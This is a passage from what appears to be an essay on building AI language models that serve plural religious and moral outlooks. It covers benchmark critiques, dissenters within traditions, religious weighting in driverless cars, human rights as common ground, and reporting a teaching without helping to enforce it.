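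*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an intermediate design, Modular Pluralism, which connects a general model to smaller ones for particular communities and uses a further model to summarise their answers. The paper instead proposes training one small model to produce the range of answers directly. That is simpler, but Modular Pluralism would let a Sunni council correct the Sunni model without changing the rest. The council would still have to check the summary, which could obscure a disagreement that was clear in the separate answers.

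Recent attempts to make a single model serve many outlooks show how easily one outlook becomes the standard for the rest. *MOREBENCH* (2025) tests whether models can reason within five ethical frameworks, drawn from Kant, Bentham, Aristotle, Scanlon and Gauthier. All five belong to Western philosophy, and about 83% of the experts who wrote the grading criteria came from the United States, Britain or Canada. The grading method would still suit a test of religious moral reasoning well, because the criteria gave nearly the same average score to good arguments for opposite conclusions (0.53 and 0.55). A tester can therefore grade reasoning on a disputed question without first deciding who is right.

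Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, have a model choose from 37 grounds for moral reasoning according to the situation and the user's language. In one example, the model chooses contractarianism when the language is Korean, which they take to reflect Confucian values, although contractarianism is usually traced to Hobbes. They use language as a stand-in for culture, which groups Mexico with Spain and Korean Baptists with Korean Buddhists. With additional training, the method raised one small model's score on their test from 58.8 to 62.8. But the test measures how well a model predicts what a described character would decide, given the values in the description. A higher score in Korean therefore shows that the model is better at applying stated values in Korean, not that it knows Korean morality.

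### Dissenters, outsiders and human rights

The people who speak for a tradition may not speak for everyone in it. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that rights for cultural groups can strengthen the men who run those groups. She wanted women, especially young women, to take part in negotiating such rights, because older women often help enforce the existing rules. The legal scholar Azizah al-Hibri, a Muslim, objected that Okin judged Islam from outside and without knowing it well.

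Both points are reasons for a builder to consult a tradition's own dissenters, some of whom will argue from its texts. Basing a model's answers on how many people hold each view won't protect those dissenters. If a tenth of a community rejects a rule about wives, a distributional model will give their answer a tenth of the time, and one that always follows the majority will never give it. Dissenters also need to be able to stop using the model. A woman who chose a strict chatbot can delete it, but her daughter may not be able to if it runs the family's phones or the school's counselling service.

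Reasonable pluralism gives least support to a model whose decisions affect people outside the tradition. Advice about a user's own diet affects mainly the user, whereas a driverless car's choice affects whoever is in the road. If a car can save either one child or two elderly criminals, it would save the child using Lahoz-Beltra's Islamic weights and the criminals using his Christian weights. The owner's religion would then determine which strangers died. Someone behind the veil of ignorance, who might turn out to be the owner or a pedestrian, would have little reason to agree to that. Cars on public roads need common rules that people of different traditions can accept, even if for different reasons.

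Human rights are Gabriel's best candidate for such common ground, because thinkers in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions have defended them. Rights against violence have more support than rights to goods such as health care, but rights against violence give less guidance. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat people, so someone has to work out what they require of a chatbot. Gabriel also argues that wide support within a society isn't enough to justify building its oppressive practices into a machine.

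Relativists have sometimes resisted this kind of limit. In 1947, while the United Nations was debating universal human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that nobody can show one culture's values to be better than another's. Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that outsiders must never interfere, because the duty to tolerate others may also be relative. In *Moral relativism*, Wong (1998) distinguishes the claim that there is no single true morality from the claim that it is wrong to judge or interfere with people who live by a different morality.

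A limit can allow a chatbot to report a tradition's teaching but not to help enforce it. A father may ask what his tradition teaches about his adult daughter's choice of husband, and the chatbot can tell him. If he then asks how to hide her passport, it should refuse, however many families in his town would approve. A rule against helping with illegal acts might not be enough, since the law in some countries lets a male guardian restrict a woman's travel.

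The refusal shouldn't change what the chatbot reports. Kazeev and Phan accept that a system may have to leave something out to comply with the law, provided it discloses the omission where it can, but they don't accept false statements for that purpose. The same distinction applies to human rights. The chatbot can decline to help the father and explain why, without telling him that his tradition forbids something it has long allowed.
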